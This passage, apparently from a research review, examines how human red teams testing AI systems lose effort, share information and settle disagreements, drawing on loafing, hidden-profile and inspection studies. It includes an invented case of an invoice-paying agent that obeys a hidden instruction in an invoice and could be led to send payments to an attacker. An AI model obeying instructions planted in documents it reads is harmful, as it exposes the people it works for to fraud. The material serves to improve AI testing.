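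Kerr (1983) found that people also cut their effort when an able partner contributed nothing, because they did not want to be exploited. However, people sometimes work harder to make up for a partner who is struggling. Their response depends on whether they think the partner can't do the work or won't. A manager who publishes everyone's totals without explanation may therefore do some harm. If one tester has few findings because her part of the system is well defended, her colleagues may decide that she is taking advantage of them.

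### What a shared reward does to effort

Money adds another problem, which would exist even if being in a group didn't change how people felt. The economist Bengt Holmström analysed it in 1982, and a simple version can be written with a few symbols.

Suppose that *n* testers split a team reward equally, and one of them could work an extra hour that adds *v* to the reward. Let *c* be the payment that would make up for that tester's time and tedium. The team gains from the hour if *v* is greater than *c*, but the tester receives only *v/n*, so they gain only if *v/n* is greater than *c*. With four testers, an hour that adds $100 brings the person who works it $25. If they would need $30 to make up for the hour, they won't work it, and the team will miss a net gain of $70.

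If a team divides up exactly what it earns, unequal shares can't give every tester enough reason to work. Each tester would need to receive the full value that their own extra effort adds, and the team can't pay the same $100 to each of four testers.

Reviewers have even less reason to take care when they check the same outputs. Suppose two reviewers share a reward equally and each catches 80% of the faults. If one takes more care and spots an additional fault, the team gains only if the other would have missed it, which happens one time in five. The careful reviewer then receives half of that gain, so the expected return on the extra care is 1/5 × 1/2, or a tenth of what a sole reviewer who kept the whole reward would get. With three reviewers, it is 1/25 × 1/3, or one seventy-fifth. Cheng (2005) argues in *Redundancy and Reliability* that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy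 less reliable than one with less.

These calculations assume that testers care only about money and leisure. Testers may also care about their reputations or the harm that a missed fault could do. Anthropic's crowdworkers generally enjoyed the task and felt motivated by the aim of making AI less harmful. The model therefore predicts whether a shared reward will raise or lower effort, but it is poor at predicting by how much.

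Holmström's argument also applies to some red teams much more than others. A crowdworker who earns a fixed sum for each set keeps the whole payment. Colleagues in an in-house team who share the credit for a thorough review are closer to the case he describes, even if no money is involved.

### Two reviewers on one output

Organisers have two people judge the same AI output in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. If each reviewer independently catches a fault with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* reviewers catches it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

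| Reviewers | Share of faults each one catches | Share they catch together |
|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 80% |
| Two | 80% | 96% |
| Two | 65% | 88% |
| Two | 55% | 80% |
| Three | 50% | 88% |

Two reviewers who keep up their effort, each independently catching 80% of faults, together catch 96%. If each relaxes to 65% because the other is there, they catch about 88%, which loses half the benefit of adding the second reviewer. A third reviewer would not improve on that if everyone then slipped to 50%. The pair still catches more than one diligent reviewer until each member falls to about 55%, so moderate loafing does not make a second reviewer pointless.

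Independence is the more fragile assumption. Suppose that two reviewers each catch 80% of faults, but that one fault in ten requires medical knowledge that neither has. Each must then catch about 89% of the other faults. Together they catch nearly all of those, which comes to about 89% of the total. This shared blind spot lowers their combined catch rate about as much as if both had relaxed and caught only 65% each, and motivating them more would not remove it.

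The formula also assumes that there is a definite fault to catch. When Anthropic had three reviewers rate how successful each attack was, the reviewers and the original attacker agreed only weakly, at 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised this to 0.49. If one reviewer flags an output and another doesn't, both may have been careful.

#### Whether the second checker sees the first verdict

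The closest laboratory match to two people reviewing one AI output is a pair of experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022), described in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). Participants handled three tasks at once in a simulated chemical plant, including quality control. Some did the quality control alone, and others believed they were the first or second checker in a pair.

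In one experiment, the second checker did not see the first one's verdicts, and neither of them loafed. In the other, second checkers who received the verdicts of a highly reliable partner did much less checking than people working alone and missed more of the remaining defects. They did not put the saved effort into their other tasks. The first checkers, who knew that someone would see their verdicts, worked as hard as people working alone.

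Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments. Loafing reduced the value of the second check without wiping it out.

Cymek then tested whether this held for people with only one task. Sixty participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, hidden in visual noise among similar-looking Fs. The images stayed blurred except where participants moved a small sharpening tool, so the computer could record how much of each image they examined and for how long. Only one image in ten contained an E.

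Twenty participants searched alone. The others believed they were the first or second member of a pair, that their partner would not see their marks, and that only the pair's combined result would count. The computers were not actually connected, and Cymek combined the results afterwards.

She had expected loafing and found none. People in pairs examined as much of each image as people working alone, and for about as long. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. Two independent searchers with the same ability as those working alone would have found about 64%. The pairs found more than that because their members individually did slightly better than people working alone, though the difference was small enough to be chance. If members with those individual scores had searched independently, their pairs would have found about 73%, so partners seem to have missed the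 same targets only slightly more often than independent searchers would. Pairs also raised more false alarms, averaging 3.0 over the whole set of images, compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They spent significantly less time searching than the first inspectors, but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. Their shorter searches may have reflected sensible use of the marks as much as a lack of effort. Pairs again found more targets than individuals.

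People's effort also depends on how good their partner seems. In an earlier study of people checking documents for errors, the second checker spent less time and missed more errors when the first was highly reliable, but not when the first was careless. In another study, inspectors looked for cracks and other flaws in ultrasound images of a copper part after a colleague who had found only 66% of them. Inspectors who had heard that this colleague was highly experienced found as many flaws as the others, apparently because the mistakes they saw outweighed the colleague's reputation.

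An AI reviewer who opens a file marked "safe" by a respected colleague is therefore in a risky position, especially if that colleague is usually right. But the experiments used short laboratory tasks with clear answers. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes Linda Onnasch, a Berlin researcher who studies loafing, who expects a much greater loss of motivation in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback. Laboratory participants also know they are being watched, so the experiments may understate the problem.

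#### Double checks in hospitals

Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) summarises a study by Westbrook and colleagues (2021) of hospital nurses giving medication. The nurses complied with compulsory double-checking rules more than 90% of the time, but they made an independent check in only 1% of cases. Compulsory double checks were not significantly associated with fewer medication errors.

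Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) gives the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' definition of an independent double check, which requires two qualified people to assess the question separately and compare their conclusions only when both have finished. A nurse who asks a colleague "this is ten milligrams, isn't it?" has spoiled the check by suggesting the answer.

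Nurses made slightly but significantly fewer errors when they chose to double-check a medicine that didn't require it. This may be because they ask for a second opinion when something looks wrong, which is when a check is most likely to help, or because they pay more attention to a check they have asked for. An observational study can't separate these explanations, so the result doesn't show that voluntary checks work and compulsory ones don't. But the study does show that high compliance with a checking rule is little evidence that people are really checking twice. An AI developer that reports two reviewers for every output should therefore say whether they judged it separately.

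### What evens out the effort

#### Make each person's work identifiable

Individual feedback has the most direct experimental support. In Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants had to cross-check an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or at the same time as a partner. People who expected only a team result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone, so two people together did no better than one. Participants who expected individual feedback performed about as well as people working alone, and their teams did better than one person.

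It is surprising that a second person added nothing, because a 25% drop does not usually cancel the benefit. If partners' misses were independent, the drop would cancel it only when people working alone caught about 89% of failures. Either the participants were that good on their own, partners tended to miss the same failures, or the experiment was too small to detect a modest advantage.

A similar study, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, supports the main finding. People who knew that a crewmate was monitoring the same system cross-checked it less and more often missed unexpected failures. Telling them that the researchers would track each person's performance and report it back reduced the effect.

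This remedy takes little extra work for an AI red team because its testers already leave a record of every prompt. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that plots, for each tester, the number of harmful requests they got the system to fulfil against the time they spent trying. Anthropic's data don't include time, which would let a manager distinguish a skilled tester from one who simply works longer. The proposal also includes bonuses and the removal of weak performers, and nobody has tested the whole package on a real team.

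In Anthropic's exercise, though, identifying workers was not enough to even out the effort. The organisers could attribute every attack to a worker, but a small minority still produced most of the attacks, and some attacks were near-copies. Tracking makes it harder to leave the work to colleagues, but people will work towards whatever the organiser counts, even if that only means writing more prompts. A count of distinct failures confirmed by a reviewer would be harder to inflate.

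Activity logs are a weak substitute for checking results. In *Lean back or lean in?*, people who inspected circuit boards after a robot and people who worked alone both spent time on the boards and searched nearly all of their surface, but those who followed the robot noticed fewer of the defects it had missed.

An organiser may also not need to even out the volume of work. If the busiest testers are the best ones, limiting them would reduce the number of useful findings. The stronger reason for a limit is variety. When 50 people write 80% of the attacks, their habits largely determine what the developer learns about its model. Ganguli and colleagues didn't try capping the number of sets per worker. A cap would solve this problem, but the organiser would have to recruit more people and would lose some work from the best testers.

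#### Give people distinct areas

If each tester is responsible for a different part of the system, nobody can assume that a colleague will cover it. Research has found that people loaf more when their contributions are duplicates, so dividing the system this way should reduce loafing. Testers also have less reason to free-ride, because a fault that one of them misses will stay missed. Two people are also less likely to report the same jailbreak.

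In AI testing, STAR assigned areas in this way, but Weidinger and colleagues did not measure effort. A tester can still neglect an assigned area, and assignment makes this easier to notice only if somebody checks what each person has done. Assignment therefore works best alongside individual records.

#### Keep teams small

A smaller team gives each member a larger share of a joint reward and makes individual work easier to see. Cutting a team from eight people to two raises each member's share from an eighth to a half. But each member still receives only half the value of their effort, and the participants in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* loafed even in teams of two. Small teams are a sensible precaution, but they don't replace individual feedback.

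Small teams also have a greater risk of shared blind spots in red-teaming, because a team of two has fewer kinds of expertise than a team of eight. A manager could keep a large pool of specialists but have them work in pairs, or have them work alone and then combine their results.

#### Hide the first verdict

The experiments on sequential checks give a good reason to hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second until both have finished. In the studies that did this, second checkers worked as hard as people working alone. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from comparing different experiments and because finding no loafing in a small sample doesn't prove there was none.

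A further step would be to hide from reviewers whether anyone has already checked an item. These experiments did not test this, since their second checkers knew their place in the sequence. Organisers of AI reviews could easily try it by mixing new and already-reviewed outputs in a single queue. Reviewers would presumably soon learn that some items get two readings, but if they can't tell which, they have less reason to relax on any particular one. Explaining the system to them openly is more honest than pretending that every item is new.

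In Cymek's study, second inspectors who could see marks raised fewer false alarms, so hiding the verdict permanently would lose that benefit. An organiser can get both benefits by collecting separate verdicts first and then letting the reviewers compare them, as the hospital definition requires. Planted faults might also help by reminding reviewers that a colleague's clean report can be wrong.

### Separate areas and the gaps between them

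When each tester has a separate area, no one else checks it, so it may go unexamined if that tester is lazy or lacks the necessary knowledge. Some faults will also fall between areas. If one person tests for dangerous chemistry and another for deception, neither may try a conversation in which the model gradually misleads a worried parent about household chemicals.

When time is short, the loss of redundancy is often worth accepting, because duplicated searching leaves other areas unsearched. Suppose four areas contain equal numbers of faults, and each of four testers has time to search one area and catches 80% of the faults in it. With one tester per area, the team finds 80% of all the faults. If two testers search one area and two search another, they find 96% of the faults in those areas but none in the others, or 48% of the total.

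The calculation changes if one area is far more dangerous than the rest. A developer that worries most about biological weapons should probably put a second tester there, even if that leaves nobody to test a less serious area. It should say in its report which area it left out. One person can also cover some areas better than others, and a tester who catches 30% of the problems needs a colleague more than one who catches 80%.

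Letting people choose what to attack does not prevent some areas from being neglected. Anthropic gave its crowdworkers an open brief, and across nearly 39,000 attacks Ganguli and colleagues saw none that tested the models' ability to write harmful code, although the models' training data had included Python. Anthropic's own staff also found that asking the model to play a malevolent character was a successful type of attack, but it was absent from the released dataset.

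A fixed list of areas, however, can leave out kinds of attack that testers should try. When Anthropic's reviewers sorted a sample of the attacks under 20 headings, they often chose "Other", so a team that followed the headings strictly would have had no reason to attempt many of those attacks. Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known harms with open exploration. An organiser could also make one tester responsible for whatever the list leaves out.

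Testers may still drift towards the easy parts of a broad assignment. Clymer and colleagues mention a rule that would discourage this by basing each tester's score on the lowest number of harmful requests they get fulfilled in any category. Someone who succeeds with twenty requests about one subject and none about another would score zero, and would have to work on the neglected subject to improve. The rule heavily penalises specialists, and everyone would score zero if one category were truly secure, so it suits requests that testers have some prospect of getting fulfilled.

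An organiser can avoid much of this conflict by assigning attacking and judging differently. Testers have a huge space to search for failures and gain little by searching the same part of it, so separate areas suit them. Reviewers judge a particular output, and a second independent reading of it takes little work compared with finding it. A team of six might therefore give each member a separate area to attack, then send every finding, along with a sample of the outputs the attacker considered harmless, to two other members for separate verdicts. The sample matters because a careless attacker's mistakes are most likely to be among the outputs they did not report.

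## How do dominant members distort what a team reports, and what corrects it?

When two reviewers reach different verdicts on a finding, most teams settle the disagreement by talking. A confident member may win the argument without knowing more than the others. The group may also spend its time on what everybody already knows, or members may lose ideas while they wait to speak.

No published study appears to have measured how dominant members distort what an AI red team reports, or what corrects it. The evidence comes from studies of students choosing imaginary candidates, solving maths problems and brainstorming, and of programmers inspecting software. Published accounts of AI exercises are unlikely to fill the gap, because final reports may leave out what people said to each other in person, as Feffer and colleagues point out in their 2026 review. The list of questions they published in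 2024 doesn't cover how members combine their findings or resolve a disagreement.

### Confidence and the appearance of competence

In 2009, the psychologists Cameron Anderson and Gavin Kilduff published two experiments on why dominant people gain influence. According to TIME's *Competence* (2009), they divided 68 graduate students into teams of four and had each team plan an imaginary environmental charity for a chance to win $400. Team members rated one another, and independent observers rated everyone from videotapes. Both groups gave the highest competence ratings to the people who spoke up most.

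To check whether dominant members really were more competent, Anderson and Kilduff gave new teams maths problems from a business school admissions test, having first collected each person's maths score from an earlier exam, the SAT. Teammates again thought the most vocal members were the best at maths, but those members hadn't given the most correct answers. The people who emerged as leaders had the same average SAT scores as everyone else, according to Scientific American's *Confidence Wins over Smarts*. Anderson's figures in Management Issues' *Survival of the loudest* show that people in the top quarter for dominance gave answers 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the bottom quarter, although the two groups were equally able.

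The teams adopted the first answer anyone suggested 94% of the time, which shows how much influence comes from speaking first. The figure doesn't measure how much harm dominance did, because the first answer to a school maths problem is often right. The dominant members also weren't worse than their colleagues, so the likely harm in following them is that the team loses whatever the quieter members knew.

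The University of Kent's *Socially dominant individuals are more confident but not necessarily more competent* reports that dominant people were more confident in their decisions but did not make better ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Looking Like a Leader Derails the Group* describes work by Locke and Anderson in which participants took a powerful person's strong eye contact, expansive posture and commanding voice as signs of ability, and so held back constructive criticism.

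A red team would probably find this distortion harder to notice than a maths team would, because there is usually no answer key. If a senior tester says that an alarming reply is "just role-play", the others can't look up whether that is right. Team members may also defer to a real expert on questions outside that person's expertise. In Balazadeh and colleagues' healthcare workshop, a group's only clinician should have had the most say on whether an answer would hurt a patient. But colleagues from computing might also have deferred to the clinician on whether the fault would survive a change of wording, which the clinician had no special knowledge of.

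### What everyone knows and what one person knows

A team can neglect important evidence even if no member is domineering. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. Each candidate had 16 attributes. Candidate A had eight good, four bad and four neutral ones, while B and C each had four good, four bad and eight neutral ones.

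In some groups, every member read all the information about the candidates. In the others, each member read all four of candidate A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, so A looked poor to each of them. Each member read different good points, so together they had all eight. The organisers warned everyone that colleagues might have information they lacked. Members then stated a preference privately, discussed the candidates and chose one.

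| What members read | Favoured A before discussion | Favoured A after discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 85% | 83% |
| Partial descriptions that made B look best | 25% | 20% | 24% |
| Partial descriptions that made B look best to some members and C to others | 21% | 17% | 12% |

Support for A fell slightly in the lower two rows, although it should have risen sharply if members had pooled what they knew. Across the experiment, 47 groups started with one candidate ahead of the others, and that candidate won in 43 of them. The few groups with partial information that chose A all had at least two members who favoured A from the start. After the discussion, members of groups with partial information remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had already read those points.

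Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. Members can identify the best choice only by combining what they know. The students may have had no reason to care, or may have disagreed about what makes a good president, so in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes gave each attribute a numerical value and paid groups to choose the best candidate. The groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the information.

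Stasser and Titus attribute the result partly to chance, because the more people know a fact, the more likely one of them is to remember and mention it. They also suggest that people tend to recall and argue for whatever supports their existing preference. *Process gains in group decision making* attributes the result instead to groups exchanging too little information of every kind. Both explanations lead to much the same advice for a manager. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that three-person groups talked more about what they all knew, but that only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

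Sharing every fact may still not lead a team to the best answer. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave individuals partial information and then a written discussion that contained every fact. Even then, the participants hardly ever found the best answer. The researchers' explanation is that people evaluate new facts in a way that fits the view they already hold.

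Replacing a human committee with AI agents may not avoid the problem. In *HiddenBench* (2025), groups of GPT-4.1 agents failed at hidden profiles much as people do, and changing their prompts did not fix the failure.

#### Three clues to one failure

As an invented example of a hidden profile in AI testing, suppose a company wants to release an AI agent that reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices. Three testers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, spend a week attacking it. All three notice that its summaries sometimes swap the day and the month.

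Each tester also notices something the others don't. Ana sees the agent open attachments from senders it has never dealt with. Ben hides a line in an invoice asking for a summary in capital letters, and the agent obeys. Chloe finds that the agent will change a supplier's bank details without asking a person to confirm. Each finding looks minor on its own, but together they suggest that a stranger could email an invoice with a hidden instruction and have the company's payments sent to his own account.

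At the Friday meeting, Ana mentions the dates. Ben and Chloe recognise the problem and add examples, which makes it seem real and common. The team agrees that wrong dates could lead to late payments, rates the fault as moderate and puts it at the top of the report. Ben considers mentioning the capital letters, but it seems silly to bring them up.

Suppose each tester has an even chance of mentioning any particular thing they saw. The chance that somebody mentions the dates is 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, while the chance that all three clues come up is (1/2)³, or 12.5%. If the testers instead wrote down nine out of ten things they noticed, the team would have all three clues 73% of the time, though somebody would still have to connect them.

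Having members rate severity privately would not solve this problem. Ana, Ben and Chloe would each probably give all three clues a low score, so the average would be low too. Pooling separate ratings protects a team from a dominant member, but it can't reveal a danger that no individual has seen. To find one, someone has to read the observations side by side.

AI testers have an advantage over the students in the experiments, who could only talk. Anyone who suspects the clues are connected can build the malicious invoice and send it to the agent, and a successful attack would settle the argument. The group therefore needs only one person to suspect the danger, as long as the group meets while there is still time to test.

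#### Where it can happen

When a team decides what to probe, members are likely to propose harms they have all read about, and they may listen politely to a specialist's unfamiliar concern but set aside no time for it. When they rate severity, the first number spoken aloud can anchor everyone else. Whoever drafts the joint report can also distort it, by deciding which observations become findings and which go into an appendix or are left out. Colleagues who check the draft will tend to look at what it contains, and few will compare it with their notes from the first day of testing. A team can therefore lose findings before any manager reads the report, though a manager may also remove some for other reasons.

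Teams of strangers may be especially likely to leave information unshared. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups work out who had committed a crime. Groups of only strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence. When each member held unique clues, groups in which at least two people knew each other were more likely to name the right suspect. The researchers concluded that strangers tended to add up their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. Many public red-teaming events put strangers together for a few hours, so their organisers have even more reason to provide a procedure for exchanging notes.

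### Ideas lost while waiting to speak

Before a team has findings to discuss, it needs ideas for attacks, and people come up with these better alone than in a group. In *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (1987), Diehl and Stroebe investigated why groups that brainstorm together produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately.

Loafing and fear of criticism mattered less than the need to take turns. In one experiment, the members of each four-person group sat in separate rooms, with lights that showed when somebody else was speaking. Some groups had to wait until nobody else was speaking, while others could ignore the lights. The groups that had to wait produced about half as many ideas, or fewer, even when members couldn't hear what the others were saying. Waiting was enough to cause the loss, presumably because people forgot ideas, decided they were no longer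 worth mentioning, or stopped thinking of new ones while they held on to the last.

Telling people they would be assessed individually made much less difference. So remedies for loafing won't recover these ideas, but letting everyone write at once should. Ten testers typing into separate documents for ten minutes have a hundred minutes of working time between them, compared with ten minutes if they take turns to speak.

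Red-teamers can try an idea to see whether it works, unlike the participants in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming studies, which mainly counted ideas. A colleague's half-successful jailbreak may therefore be a better starting point than anything a tester would have thought of alone. This is a reason to share results once attacks are under way, but a much weaker reason to brainstorm aloud at the start.

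### Should everyone speak equally?

Equal speaking time is one possible remedy for both dominance and waiting. In the study most often cited to support it, *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley and colleagues gave 192 small groups a varied set of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, which the researchers attributed to a general "collective intelligence". Among the groups whose speech they recorded, those with more uneven turn-taking tended to score lower. The correlation was −0.41, which corresponds to about 17% of the variation in scores.

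This was a correlation, so it can't show that making people take turns would improve a group. Capable groups may share speaking time more evenly because more of their members have something to say. When the researchers analysed turn-taking together with the share of women and members' skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, only that skill remained a statistically significant predictor.

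Later studies disagree about whether groups have a general intelligence factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found no support for the claim about turn-taking, while members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed data from the original study and others and found little evidence of a general factor. Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies covering 1,356 groups and did find one, which was better predicted by how groups worked together than by members' individual skill.

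The case for enforcing equal turns is therefore weak. Equal turns also don't ensure that testers raise anything new, since Ana, Ben and Chloe could speak equally and still spend the whole meeting on dates. A chair would do better to ask each tester for something nobody else has mentioned.

### Procedures that might correct the report

Six common procedures deal with different parts of the problem. The table lists the expected effect of each, based on how it works. Few of these effects have full experimental support, and none has been shown in AI testing.

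| Procedure | Influence of a confident member | Clues that one person holds | Ideas lost while waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing findings before discussion | Reduced, since others have already committed their observations to paper | Recorded, but somebody must read and connect them | Largely prevented |
| Nominal group technique | Reduced during collection and voting, less so in between | Each gets a hearing | Largely prevented |
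| Delphi rounds | Reduced further, because nobody knows who said what | Shared only if reasons circulate with the ratings | Largely prevented |
| Anonymous ratings alone | Reduced, if people rate before they talk | Not shared | No effect |
| Leader speaks last | Reduced for the leader only | More likely to come up | No effect |
| Recorded dissent | Unchanged in the room, but readers see the other view | Preserved if the holder objects | No effect |

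#### Write first and rate later

Writing before discussion is the easiest of these procedures, and it has some direct support. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, citing a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people who are asked to recall relevant information before a meeting are more likely to mention facts that only they know.

The usual form asks each tester for a finding and a severity rating together. A tester who has already called the capital letters trivial may then read the other clues with that judgement in mind, as the participants in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's experiment seem to have done. Hearing other people's conclusions early can also do harm. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the information that followed and made worse decisions.

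This suggests an order of work in which each tester first lists what they saw, including things that seem too small to report, without saying how serious they are. Everyone then reads all the lists and looks for combinations that seem dangerous, and the team tests them. After the tests, each person rates severity in private, and then the team discusses. Nobody appears to have tested this whole sequence, in AI or elsewhere, but each step responds to a failure that experiments have shown.

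If testers list everything, their lists will be long and colleagues may skim them. A shared spreadsheet that groups observations by the part of the system involved would help, as would assigning one person to look for links between them.

The wording of the task may also matter. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Stewart had students discuss a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, while others believed they could only make a judgement. When the critical clues were scattered among members, the groups that thought the case was solvable did better than the others. A team leader could therefore ask "what is the worst thing that these observations could add up to?" instead of "what did we think of the system?".

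#### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique is a structured meeting, unlike psychologists' "nominal groups", which are individuals whose work is pooled. Members first write down their ideas in silence. The chair then goes round the table, taking one idea from each person at a time and writing it up without comment, until the lists run out. The group discusses each item, mainly to clarify it. Finally, members rank or rate the items in private, and the chair adds up the votes.

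Going round the table one item at a time stops a dominant tester from filling the board with ten of her own points before anyone else has offered one. It also means Ben has to say something when his turn comes, even if his idea about capital letters sounds silly. In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq compared this procedure with ordinary discussion and with Delphi, using groups of seven who listed the duties of a student dormitory counsellor. Both structured methods produced considerably more ideas than discussion. The task had no correct answer, so the result is better evidence that these methods keep ideas from being lost than that they make severity ratings more accurate.

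#### Delphi rounds and anonymous ratings

In a Delphi exercise, a coordinator collects judgements from people who never meet, sends everyone an anonymous summary and invites them to revise, usually for two or more rounds. In their 2001 review of the experiments, Rowe and Wright found five in which Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups, one in which they were less accurate and two ties. They also found that Delphi usually did better than averaging people's first answers. Most of this research concerned forecasts and factual estimates.

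A red team would need to adapt the method. If the coordinator sends round only the average score, people with a minority view may move towards it simply because it is the average. If the coordinator sends round the reasons for the scores, they can assess those. For example, Chloe may rate the bank details as a minor fault until she reads an unsigned comment that the agent also obeys text inside invoices. Several rounds take days, however, and a team may not have that long before a release.

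Anonymous ratings without the later rounds are quicker and prevent people from following the first speaker, but in a team of four everyone may know who wrote what. How the organiser combines the ratings also matters. If five reviewers score a finding 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9 out of 10, the average is 3.4 and the median is 2, and neither number shows that one person sees an emergency. That reviewer may have misunderstood the output or be the only one who understood it. A good rule is to ask for reasons whenever scores are far apart and to keep every rating, as in the STAR exercise.

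#### A leader who speaks last

A leader has good reason to speak last, because Locke and Anderson found that people withhold criticism from confident leaders, and in the maths experiment the first suggestion nearly always became the answer. Neither study directly compared leaders who spoke first with leaders who spoke last, and neither involved testers. But speaking last takes almost no effort, so a manager doesn't need much evidence to adopt it as a rule.

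Having leaders speak last has limits. Colleagues may already know what the leader thinks, especially if they have worked together for years. A silent leader may also be withholding a clue, so it makes sense for leaders to submit their written observations with everyone else's and hold back only their opinions. The rule also doesn't stop a dominant colleague without a title from speaking first.

#### Recorded dissent

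Groups rarely adopt a lone dissenter's choice. In Stasser and Titus's experiment, 25 groups began with three members supporting one candidate and one supporting another, and none chose the lone member's candidate. A report that gave only each group's conclusion would have left out all 25 disagreements.

Letting members attach a signed or anonymous objection gives the report's readers a chance to look again, though it doesn't improve the group's own judgment. It works only if a member realises there is something to object to. Ben had no objection to record about the payments because he didn't know he held part of a serious finding. Organisers should therefore also keep the raw observations, so that anyone who later learns of a similar attack can search them.

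### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the decision the group seems about to make. This is more comfortable than waiting for a member to object unprompted, because nobody has to take the objections personally when raising them is someone's assigned role.

That comfort may be why it works less well. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people assigned to argue it. Groups produced more and better solutions when the dissent was sincere. The researchers varied what the group knew about the advocate's real opinion, but no version of the role matched a sincere dissenter. In related work the same year, Nemeth's team found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for the position they already held.

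A critic may still be better than none, and other research has found that assigned criticism improves on simply accepting an expert's plan. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a procedure in which members argue for assigned options. Groups that used this procedure brought up more information than groups in free discussion, including more that only one member held.

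The results on disagreement are mixed. Stasser and Titus expected groups whose members preferred different candidates to search their information more thoroughly, but found no sign of this. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) later found that groups with real disagreement at the start solved hidden profiles more often, even when nobody initially preferred the best option. The difference remains unexplained, but the later study was designed specifically to test the effect of dissent.

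A red team can easily find its sincere dissenters by having members rate outputs privately. If four people call an output harmless and one calls it dangerous, the chair can ask the dissenter to make their case first. If everybody agrees, the chair can appoint a critic, recognising that this is a substitute for sincere dissent. Recruiting people with different backgrounds should also produce more real disagreement than assigning roles to people who think alike.

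### Do meetings find anything that individuals miss?

Software inspection is the closest practical comparison to a red team's findings meeting. Programmers read code or a specification, note the faults and meet to discuss them. For years, the standard advice was that the meeting mattered because people would notice new faults as they talked.

Lawrence Votta questioned the need for inspection meetings in *Does Every Inspection Need a Meeting?* (1993), using data from inspections at AT&T. Inspectors found only around 5% of the faults in the meetings, having found the rest while reading alone. The meetings also caused delays because everyone had to be free at the same time. Votta suggested replacing most of them with conversations between the author and individual reviewers, or with written comments.

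His data came from ordinary work, where inspectors knew that a meeting would follow. Controlled experiments provide a better test. In 1997, Adam Porter and Philip Johnson compared two experiments that they had run independently, mostly with students. Neither showed that groups that met found more real faults than groups whose members worked separately and pooled their results. Groups sometimes found new faults in meetings, but they could also lose faults that a member had already found, by failing to record them or by talking the finder out of them.

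Votta's figure doesn't apply directly to AI testing. Programmers inspecting a document all see the same lines, but testers talking to a chatbot each see different replies. The testers' observations overlap less, so there may be more to gain from combining them. The inspection studies are good evidence against relying on meetings to generate findings, but weaker evidence against using meetings to connect findings.

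#### The value of throwing findings out

A serious argument for meetings is that they also remove mistakes. In Johnson's experiment, groups that met discarded significantly more false reports than groups that did not. In AI testing, a false report can waste an engineer's day, for example on a "leaked password" that the model invented, and a developer who receives a report full of such errors will learn to ignore the next one. People who have worked alone may be too attached to their discoveries to see the flaws in them.

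The value of the filtering depends on how many real findings the meeting rejects along with the mistakes, and how serious they are. Suppose testers submit 100 findings, of which 60 are real and 40 are mistaken, and a meeting rejects 30 of the mistakes and 6 of the real findings. The team avoids 30 pointless investigations but misses 6 real faults, so the filtering is worthwhile only if missing one real fault is less bad than carrying out five pointless investigations. That may well be true when the fault is putting dates in the wrong order, but it is plainly false when the fault is an agent sending a company's money to a stranger.

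A team can get much of this benefit without a vote. Software inspectors often have to argue about whether something is a fault, but with an AI system, someone other than the finder can rerun the prompt, several times if the replies vary, and check any supposed secret against the facts. One failure to reproduce an output doesn't prove that the finding was false, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so the record should include the number of attempts the checker made.

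Reproducing an output can't settle whether it is harmful, so people still need to discuss that. The discussion is safer if members can lower a finding's priority but can't delete it. The team would keep rejected findings in a separate list, with the reason for each rejection and the name of the person who checked it. Any finding that would be severe if true would stay in the main report until somebody had tried to reproduce it.

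## What does each way of paying testers reward?

Pay affects which flaws testers look for, because they don't have time to look for them all. A flat wage lets them follow a slow lead but pays nothing extra for finding a flaw. A bounty can pay well for a flaw, but testers aren't paid for searches that fail.

In their 2026 review, Feffer and colleagues found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for bias and safety problems, and warned against perverse incentives. The table shows what each scheme is likely to encourage. Most entries are inferred from how the scheme pays, and evidence from AI testing supports only some of them.

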